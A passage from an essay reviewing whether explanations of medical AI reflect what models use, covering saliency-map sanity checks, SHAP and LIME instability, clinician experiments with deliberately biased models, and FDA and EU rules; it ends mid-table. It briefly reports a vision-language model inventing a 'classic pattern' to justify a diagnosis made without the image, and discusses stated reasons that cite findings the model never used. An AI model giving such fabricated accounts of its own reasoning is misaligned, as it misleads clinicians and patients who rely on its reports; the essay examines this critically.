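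Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with changed inputs, and they derive how many runs this takes if there is a limit to how fast the output can change. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a shift of up to 5% in one input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs with randomly chosen values would detect this at least 92% of the time without any false alarms, which makes the method practical for a blood marker. The same check on ten pixels together, such as a watermark on an X-ray, takes about 20,000 runs, so testing even a small part of an image requires much more computation.

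A rerun still shows only what the model would do. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, smoking raised blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. SHAP ranked smoking last of the four inputs because it added little to the prediction once the model had the patient's blood pressure. The ranking is a fair description of the model, but a patient who took it for medical advice might decide there was no point in quitting.

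### Heat maps of a network that knows nothing

The best-known test of heat maps for images replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The network loses everything it has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. Using this and other checks, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some heat-map methods produce maps that do not depend on the model or on what it learned.

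A second check uses a network trained on images with randomly assigned labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that a network trained this way on handwritten digits performed no better than chance, yet many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for a picture of a zero. Only two of the methods fully passed both checks.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, which needs neither a model nor training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. This copies part of the picture into the map, and the outline of a photographed bird stays visible no matter how many layers are random. On a chest X-ray, edges follow the ribs, the heart and often the tumor, so a map that only traced edges could look medically convincing.

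Newer methods can pass this test, in which a map should change when the network's weights are randomized. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), a second network learns which parts of an image to cover, and the resulting maps became less similar to the originals as more layers of the network being explained were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports large changes for a more recent type of network. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about the original network.

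The 2020 study also removed the pixels its maps ranked highest from the training images, then trained new classifiers on what was left. The new classifiers were much less accurate, so the removed pixels contained useful information. This is weaker evidence that the original classifier used those pixels, because it may have relied on something else.

### Where the model looked and what it took

A heat map can correctly show where a network found its evidence but leave out what that evidence was, which matters most to a clinician. A typical map gives each place in the image one number, but a network may extract several things from the same place. Suppose a fracture line in the hip adds 1.3 to the log odds and bone texture typical of old age adds 1.0 there. The map shows 2.3 over the hip. A second network that ignored the line and took all 2.3 from the texture would produce the same map, although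 it had only recognized that the patient was elderly.

Comparing the maps with a radiologist's outline of the fracture does not distinguish the networks, because both maps would match it. Covering the hip does not distinguish them either, because it removes the line and the texture together. Someone would have to erase the line but keep the texture, then measure how far the output falls. A developer could instead match patients with and without fractures on bone texture, much as Badgeley and colleagues matched them on age.

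### Repeated runs and retrained models

LIME tests the model on randomly altered versions of the patient's data, so two runs on the same patient can produce different lists of important inputs. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, measure how much these lists vary. Their weight of evidence concerns a claim about the explanation, such as "these three inputs are the relevant ones", not whether the patient is ill.

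The researchers run the method many times on one patient and average the results to decide which inputs count as relevant. The posterior probability of the claim is the share of runs that select exactly those inputs. The prior is 1/2ᵏ for a claim about k inputs, as if a coin flip decided whether each one was relevant. For three inputs the prior is 1/8, or −1.95 in log odds. If 80% of the runs agree, the posterior log odds are +1.39, and the weight of evidence is

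$$1.39-(-1.95)=3.34$$

The weight is infinite when every run agrees. On a diabetes dataset, SHAP selected the same inputs in every run for all 50 patients tested, while LIME did so for 5. On heart disease data, SHAP did so for 25 patients and LIME for 11.

Most of the other scores were positive, which Conti and colleagues take as a sign that both methods are internally consistent. That seems generous, because a method can score positive while giving a different list four times out of five, which a clinician would not call consistent. With three inputs, a claim that only 20% of the runs support still has a weight of +0.56, because 20% is more than one in eight.

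A method can also be consistently wrong. In another experiment, Conti and colleagues trained a random forest on data with three informative inputs and seven noisy copies or mixtures of them. At some noise levels, LIME's lists matched the informative inputs better than they matched the forest's ranking of the inputs it used. LIME seems to have sampled too wide an area around each case, since the mismatch shrank when the researchers narrowed it. A clinician would struggle to catch an error like this, because the explanation would be consistent with medical knowledge even where the model was not.

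Retraining the model introduces more variation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, that SHAP rankings were unstable on 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained models with different random seeds. They also prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of every input can be both faithful to each model and stable under retraining. As with age and bone density, SHAP may be describing each model correctly even though the rankings differ. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging over at least 25 models and reporting correlated inputs as tied. This gives a better account of the data, but the number a clinician sees comes from one model, which the average may not describe.

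Changing the type of model has a similar effect. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four types of model on data from 1,500 people to recognize who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but body mass index ranked third in one and last in two others. According to LIME, alcohol consumption raised the same participant's probability of a heart attack in two models and lowered it in the other two.

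Some rankings are more stable. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* uses synthetic data to predict which hospital staff will leave, and its rankings from 20 runs had an average correlation of 0.94. However, each run continued from a saved version of the network, which probably made the rankings more alike.

Different methods can also disagree about one prediction from one model. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This doesn't prove that any of the methods was wrong, because they can measure different things. For the blood marker whose risk rises and then falls, SHAP gives +2 and the gradient gives −0.5, and both are correct.

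### A misleading percentage

Explanation methods differ in how faithfully they reflect what a model does. In a review of medical imaging, *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) pool results from 67 studies and report fidelity of 0.81 for LIME, 0.38 for SHAP and 0.54 for Grad-CAM. They also write that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30–40% fidelity, but their pooled results support that claim only for SHAP.

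These numbers are correlations. The reviewers describe a procedure that covers the regions an explanation marks as important, measures how much the prediction changes, and correlates the changes with the importance scores. A correlation of 0.38 does not mean that 38% of explanations are right, nor does it follow from such correlations that explanations misrepresent the model in 55–68% of cases, as the review claims. The test may also favor LIME, which itself works by covering patches of the image. More than 75% of the variation between the studies went beyond what chance would produce, so even the averages are hard to interpret. At most, they suggest that SHAP's scores for image regions are a poor guide to how much covering those regions changes the prediction.

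### Reasons that a language model writes

A vision-language model can write fluent reasons for its diagnosis. Clinicians may find these more natural than a bar chart, but they are more text from the same model, which can write a plausible sentence without having used the facts in it. The stated reasons may cite a finding that had no effect on the diagnosis, or leave out a cue that affected it.

The experiments with missing images include clear examples of the first error, such as the sarcoidosis diagnosis that Claude based on demographics and a "classic pattern". The demographics were in the prompt but the pattern was invented, and a clinician who read only that line could not tell which reason was real. Written reasoning can still be useful even when it is incomplete, as when Claude acknowledged that the image was missing.

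These experiments do not measure how often stated reasons mislead when a scan is present. To find out, a researcher could change one thing at a time and compare the answer with the reasons:

| What the researcher changes | What happens to the answer | Sign of an unfaithful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age, sex or race in the prompt | Changes | The reasons cite only the scan |
| The scan, for one without the finding | Stays the same | The reasons still cite the finding |
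| One word, such as "mole" to "lesion" | Changes | The reasons cite only medical facts |

The researcher would have to run each version of the prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears, because a language model may give different answers to the same prompt.

### How defenders could show that approximation is enough

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept nearly all of this. They claim only that an approximate explanation helps a clinician predict and use the system, and a method that fails in the worst case may still help with the models and patients she usually sees. Carriero and colleagues stress the limits of these methods but consider them good tools for describing a model. An experiment by Wang and Yin also gives the defenders some direct support, because explanations made people better at predicting a model's output.

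A stronger test would randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction alone, the prediction with its real explanation, or the prediction with an equally polished explanation from a different model. Without the third group, researchers could not tell whether the explanation's content helped or whether seeing any explanation made clinicians more careful. Each clinician would estimate what the system would output if the patient belonged to another group or lacked the finding, and the researchers would compare those estimates with the system's actual outputs. Patient A's explanation would be good enough if clinicians who saw it estimated that the system would output roughly 17% for the same patient in the 2% group, even if the explanation did not match the network's calculation in any other respect.

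The test should also check diagnoses against a reliable standard, with separate results for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong. An explanation that raised accuracy only by making clinicians agree with a usually correct system would do harm whenever the system was wrong.

A fourth group could rerun the system with changed inputs, as Babic and colleagues suggest. For a model with a dozen named inputs, rerunning shows exactly how each change affects the output, and it is hard to see how an approximate explanation could do better. Explanations could help more with scans, where findings are harder to change, but the evidence that explanations report what the model used is also weakest for scans.

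## Whether clinicians notice when a prediction ignores the patient

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which hospital clinicians received advice from an AI model that rated pneumonia likely in patients aged 80 or over. In effect, the model treated everyone of that age like Patient C, whom nobody had examined. The experiment tested whether clinicians would notice such errors and whether heat maps would help.

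The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Online, they worked through nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. The first two cases came without AI. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions. (In the ninth case, the advice came from a hypothetical colleague.)

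Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician gave nine answers on the three biased cases, and the biased predictions led to about one extra wrong answer in those nine. Heat maps reduced this loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made the loss slightly worse or may have prevented more than half of it. This is a weak result for a safeguard that was supposed to expose this kind of error.

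### What the heat maps showed

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes two maps that color parts of X-rays to explain a model's prediction. The standard model's map colors an area of the lung in a patient who has pneumonia. The researchers trained the biased model to predict age, which it could do partly from bone density, and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its map colors the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who doesn't have pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, even though the biased model's maps clearly highlighted bones.

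In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had expected participants to notice such maps and disregard the predictions. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have.

Heat maps often fail because they don't accurately show what the model used. Here the map was accurate but hard to interpret. A clinician had to know that the colors mark what influenced the model, notice that pneumonia doesn't show in the collarbones, conclude that the prediction was worthless, and then ignore it. She could go wrong at any step. Jabbour gives a similar reason, that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

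Two other reasons seem plausible, though the experiment did not test them. Pneumonia is unsurprising in an 85-year-old, so clinicians may have accepted the prediction without examining the map. They may also have assumed that the software could detect something in the bones that they couldn't. That assumption has some basis, since models can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do.

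The participants were younger than average and were answering a web survey, not treating patients. They were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and radiologists might have understood the maps better. The participants would probably have found a sentence such as "this prediction would be the same if the lungs were clear" easier to act on than a map with the skeleton colored in.

### Trust, accuracy and catching errors

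Jabbour and colleagues could measure the harm because they reported the standard and biased models separately. Studies of explanations often report a single average, or ask clinicians whether they trust the system, and neither would have revealed it. An explanation can affect three things:

- how much clinicians trust the system
- how accurate they are when the system is right
- how often they catch its errors when it is wrong

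To measure the second and third, researchers can ask for a diagnosis before and after the clinician sees the AI's advice. Von Felten and colleagues use two rates, which they take from earlier work by Schemmer and others:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{cases in which she switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{cases in which she keeps her own right answer}}{\text{cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

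Ideally both would be 1. Cases where the clinician and the AI agree from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI.

Suppose a doctor and a program each diagnose the same 100 patients. Both are right on 60 of them and wrong on 10. Only the program is right on another 20, and only the doctor is right on the remaining 10.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with a persuasive explanation |
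|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 60 | 60 |
| She switches to the program's right answer | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| She keeps her own right answer | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Final diagnoses that are right | 79 | 80 |

The explanation raises her accuracy by one point, but she now catches two of the program's errors instead of five. It would still look like a success in a study that reported only average accuracy. If the program later moves to a clinic where it is wrong more often, the same explanation will lower her accuracy.

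*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted the system more and felt more confident in their diagnoses when the same kind of support came with explanations. This is helpful if the system is right about the patient, but an increase in trust doesn't show whether the prediction rests on the patient or on population statistics.

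Clinicians can like an explanation and still make wrong diagnoses when using it. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) describes a small survey of 33 participants, most of them physicians and 15% medical students. They saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each of several types of explanation. They gave their best ratings to a box around the suspicious area combined with a written report, but even with that combination, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted the false AI diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, and participants rated them as harder to understand than no explanation.

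### Skin diagnoses by doctors and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated right from wrong advice in a larger experiment with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the paper on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

A classifier diagnosed photographs of skin, and participants saw its answer in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with a heat map, with similar photographs that carried the same diagnosis, or with reasons written by GPT-4V, an early vision-language model. GPT-4V wrote reasons for a diagnosis the classifier had already made, so those reasons could not show how the classifier reached it.

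The members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each saw 12 photographs, chosen so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table breaks down the change in percentage points.

| Form of advice | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
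| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Forms of advice that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations made people follow the advice more often without helping them judge it. The written reasons persuaded people even when dermatologists had rated those reasons as poor. When the classifier was wrong, they caused a significantly larger loss than the prediction alone.

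Written reasons performed best overall only because the classifier was right five times in six. If it had been right half the time and people had responded in the same way, written reasons would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the other three forms by about 3. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that a model does more harm when it is wrong than good when it is right, and that the public benefited because the team had been able to train very good models for this task.

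The physicians had a harder task, typing their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least from written reasons (about 18), though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw.

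Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice because they check an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople use it to form an opinion. This account is reasonable, but the numbers support it less well than they seem to. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If the AI's wrong answer replaces a physician's own wrong answer, her score stays the same even though she has been misled. How often physicians adopted the AI's particular mistake would be a better measure.

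The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' count of "deferential" participants, those who got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. A physician would see two or three AI errors among her 12 cases. If she ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each, she would get all of them wrong roughly three times in four, and the researchers would count her as deferential. The count therefore partly measures skill, which may help explain why deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice, and why 320 medical students who did the same task were counted as deferential more often than the physicians.

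A more convincing benefit of the written reasons is that physicians who saw them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This pattern held even when the AI was wrong. It is useful even if the diagnosis doesn't improve, because a physician who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

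### Whether to see the advice first

Half of the participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw the answer first. Final accuracy was the same in both groups. But among physicians who read written reasons, seeing the answer first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points. With 153 physicians divided among eight groups, that difference is three or four people.

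In the preprint, Xu and colleagues claim that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when that answer was wrong. In the journal abstract, listed by Stanford University, they claim only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The more cautious claim fits the evidence better. They still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

Other research, however, favors showing the software's suggestions early. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite work in which early suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy, while suggestions made after the doctor had formed a hypothesis made little difference. The two findings are compatible because a clinician who hasn't made up her mind is easier to influence, which helps her when the software is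 right and harms her when it is wrong. If a model may be ignoring the patient, it seems safer to ask the clinician for her own assessment before she sees the model's, since her judgment is then at least on record.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues report the clearest benefit from an explanation. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. One randomly assigned group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats.

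| What GPT-4 provided | Radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses they also gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

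The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives a range if the share differed depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the reasoning helps physicians find and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this explanation only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists repeated the list's first diagnosis most of the time even when it was wrong. They repeated about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they read the reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw one diagnosis and little or no explanation.

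So the gain must have come mostly from other sources. One was better advice, since GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more readily. When GPT-4 was right but its explanation was flawed, they gave the same diagnosis 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81% with the plain output.

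Spitzer and colleagues checked for the first of these effects in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the reasoning still had a significant advantage. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the ranked list, which had looked worst overall. The effect of the reasoning was no longer significant in these cases. Spitzer and colleagues note that this second check drops the cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

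The experiment also did not record what each radiologist would have said without help. A radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 may have followed it or made the same mistake independently. A radiologist who rejected a wrong diagnosis did not necessarily find the right one.

Step-by-step reasoning probably helps radiologists on hard cases, at least with a model as good as GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. But this experiment used whatever errors GPT-4 happened to make, and neither it nor the skin disease experiment tested a model that relied on the patient's group instead of the patient's findings. Physicians in the skin disease experiment could hardly have noticed such a model, because they did not know the patient's age or history.

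### Results from other studies

For *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians had evaluated explanations of medical images, and found 51. At the last stage of selection, they rejected another 90 papers because no health professional had helped evaluate the explanations.

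In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the prediction came with a heat map. The prediction added 5.2 percentage points and the map another 0.8, or one more right answer in 125. These averages don't show whether the map helped the surgeons catch the AI's errors. Accuracy could rise slightly even if they caught fewer.

The review also found that the type of explanation seems to matter. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Feature attributions more often improved opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. They treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well designed.

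*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 2.8 percentage points higher with a system that explained its diagnoses in medical terms than with a standard one. Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system, a sign of greater mental effort. This suggests that they at least examined the image again before overruling the system or giving in to it.

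In another study, information about the system's performance helped participants as much as explanations of its predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* divided 121 participants into three groups. One saw data on the model's performance, another saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and the third saw examples. Sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when participants used a clinical rule instead of the AI. People who prefer testing systems to explaining them could cite this result, but it doesn't show how the groups compared when the model was wrong.

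Many developers have not yet asked whether clinicians notice when a prediction ignores the patient. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in small clinics. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and only two showed any to users. None tested whether users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

### When people get the base rate wrong too

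A model with the wrong base rate does less damage if the person using it knows the right one. Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when both the model and the user are unreliable. The 46 online participants, who were not clinicians, decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, based on ten symptoms that all three diseases can cause. Each participant used two versions of a screening tool, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. They gave a diagnosis, saw the tool's advice and could then change their diagnosis.

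The researchers counted how often each participant chose each disease, without asking for any calculations. Someone who takes base rates into account should choose a cold most often and dengue least often, while someone who neglects them should choose all three diseases about equally. The researchers also tracked the diagnoses participants made before seeing any advice. If a participant chose dengue more and more often at this stage, she had absorbed the tool's bias and was no longer simply deferring to it.

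When the tool had been trained on too many dengue cases, participants found it harder to judge when to rely on it. Their neglect of base rates also worsened, and the two biases reinforced each other. With the balanced version, participants learned to rely on the tool more appropriately as they went along. The study was small and used laypeople and invented patients, so it is weak evidence of how strongly physicians would react. But it raises the possibility that a clinician who uses a biased system every day gradually adopts its base rate, so that even her first opinion of a case is no longer independent of the system. Experiments with a dozen cases and one answer per case would miss this effect.

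Psychologists have found that people handle base rates better as counts, such as "200 of every 1,000 people in this group", than as percentages. Von Felten and colleagues note that even counts require some mental arithmetic, and they suggest using words such as "rarely" and "very often" instead. Words are easier to understand, but a clinician could not use them to check whether a program had assumed 2% or 20%.

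Even with the right base rate, a radiologist still has to combine the program's opinion with her own. Suppose she has seen Patient A's finding and arrived at 71% herself, and the program then reports 71% too. If she treats it as a colleague with separate evidence as strong as her own, she multiplies her odds by 10 a second time and arrives at 96%. If the program relied on the same shadow she did, its agreement adds almost nothing, and she should stay near 71%. If it detected a sign she had overlooked, she should go higher, but she can't tell which happened because the screen looks the same in both cases.

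The hip-fracture researchers simulated a clinician who makes a similar mistake with a patient's age and recent falls, but they did not observe a real one. To find out how often clinicians make it, researchers would have to ask them for a probability before and after the program's advice, and vary how much of the program's evidence they had already seen. A clinician who raised her estimate by the same amount regardless of what she had seen would be treating the program's agreement as new evidence even when it rested on facts she already had.

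## What regulators and insurance rules require

American and European rules push developers to help clinicians understand their software, but mostly by describing the product. A clinician could read everything a developer has to disclose and still not know what one patient's number rests on. For example, if a radiologist and a program both arrive at 71%, she might not be able to tell whether the program used the same shadow she did. A California law comes closer to requiring that information, but it covers health insurance, not diagnosis.

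### The American exemption

In the United States, software for diagnosing disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The latest guidance on the exemption, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 29 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Software qualifies if its developer intends it to meet all four of these conditions:

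1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

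Exempt software does not need the FDA's clearance or approval. In effect, Congress let the clinician's review replace the regulator's, so it matters what counts as being able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a program where someone types in the group and the findings.

| What the FDA recommends disclosing | What a clinician would learn about Patients A and B |
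|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patient population | Whether the program is meant for patients like these |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter | That the group and the findings both count |
| Method, development data and validation results | Possibly how common the disease was in the data |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | A's group and one finding, B's group and two findings |

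The second row would also expose process variables, such as whether a doctor had ordered a troponin test.

The "possibly" in the third row matters more because the FDA does not specifically mention the disease rate. It wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the development data represent their own patients, and suggests describing subgroups, disease conditions, collection sites, sex and ethnicity. A developer could describe the data at length and still leave out that 20% of the patients had the disease. A clinic needs that figure to correct the score for its own base rate.

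The FDA expects clinicians to be able to see which of a patient's details influenced a recommendation, as one of its examples shows. A program reads a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer discloses that the algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The program still fails the fourth condition, partly because the clinician cannot tell which information it took from the record or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. The developer also gives too little detail about the data, such as how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.

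In an example that passes, a program suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. It shows the patient's average steps beside those of people in the database with similar age, disease severity and demographics. That is close to what Patient A's clinician needs, because she would see both the patient's own measurement and the group the program compares it with.

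The recommendations aren't binding, and a developer may satisfy the condition in some other way. More importantly, the guidance doesn't explain how a developer should establish that the listed variables influenced the output. A developer who relied on the conditional version of SHAP could in good faith list a variable that the model never uses. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but that would only show whether clinicians understood the list and wouldn't check its accuracy.

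The exemption does not cover urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry has no time for review and is more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. A sepsis alarm therefore remains a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without clarifying which decisions are time-critical. Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, though the FDA does mention AI and machine learning as methods that a developer might have to summarize.

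### Why image analysis falls outside it

Software that analyzes a scan fails the first condition, however well its developer explains it. The FDA counts X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology slides, photographs of skin, and ordinary photographs analyzed for a medical purpose as medical images. It treats ECG waveforms and genetic sequences the same way, as signals or patterns.

The radiologist's report on the same scan is medical information, so software may use it and remain exempt. A program that combines the finding a radiologist types in for Patient A with the group's disease rate could qualify for the exemption, but a program that finds the shadow on the scan without the radiologist can't.

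The first condition follows the statute, but it also makes technical sense. A clinician can check a typed finding, and a program that receives no image can't infer the patient's age or race from one.

It is a little odd that the requirement of a reviewable basis does not apply to image software, where explanations are least reliable and population cues are hardest to see. The developer of such a device must satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, but can do so with trials and accuracy figures. American law therefore roughly follows the Validation View for programs that read scans and the Explanation View for programs that read text.

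Even a perfect disclosure would only give clinicians the chance to review the basis for a model's advice. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps showed clinicians that the model was relying on bones to assess pneumonia, and many followed its advice anyway.

### What European hospitals are entitled to know

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on *high-risk* systems. Software can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Diagnostic software is generally high-risk for the first reason, since Annex I lists the Medical Device Regulation among its product laws. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that a narrow category of low-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, can fall outside the high-risk category.

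*Article 13* and *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes in amended form, set out the relevant duties. Under Article 13, a developer must make a high-risk system transparent enough for "deployers" to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer of a diagnostic system is usually a hospital. The developer must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that may affect that accuracy.

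Article 13 qualifies the requirements that would help with Patient A. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". They must also cover its performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training data, but both only "when appropriate". The share of patients in the training data who had the disease seems to be the most relevant fact about that data for a diagnostic probability. Article 13 does not mention it, so a developer could argue that a general description is enough.

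Instructions for use also describe the product as a whole. A clinician might learn from them that the model uses age and ancestry, but not how much these contributed to one patient's score.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The developer must enable them, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of automation bias
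- interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available"
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system.

The third item comes closest to requiring an explanation of one prediction. However, a developer could answer it by saying whether an interpretation tool such as SHAP was available, even if none was. That answer wouldn't show whether a clinician interprets the output correctly.

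Awareness of automation bias is also of limited use without information about the individual case. A clinician who knows that people over-rely on software may distrust all of its predictions a little more, when she should distrust the prediction for Patient C a lot and the one for Patient B hardly at all. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether a developer has met these duties. For diagnostic software, an authority could mix some deliberately wrong predictions into a set of test cases and count how many the clinicians catch, which would be more informative than reading a warning in the manual.

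The developer has to document much more for the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the whole Act, lists the required technical documentation, which includes the system's general logic, the relevance of its parameters, the origin and main characteristics of the training data, and the assumptions about the groups of people on whom the system will be used. An official with this file could probably find out that 20% of the training patients had the disease, but the clinician has no general right to see the file.

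### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

None of these duties applies to diagnostic devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them shortly before the high-risk rules were due to start. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
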